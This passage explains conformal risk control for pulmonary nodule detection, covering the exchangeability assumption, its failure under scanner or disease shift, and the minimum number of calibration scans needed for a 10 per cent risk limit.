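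They also assume that the calibration scans and the new scan are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Informally, as *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) explains, the calibration scans must be representative of the new one. A new scanner or an unfamiliar disease breaks this assumption, so the guarantee can fail in the cases where passes are most likely to share an error. A hospital can collect new calibration scans after changing its scanner, but a 10 per cent limit needs at least nine of them. With fewer, 1/(n + 1) alone exceeds 0.10, and the method must mark the entire scan as tumour.
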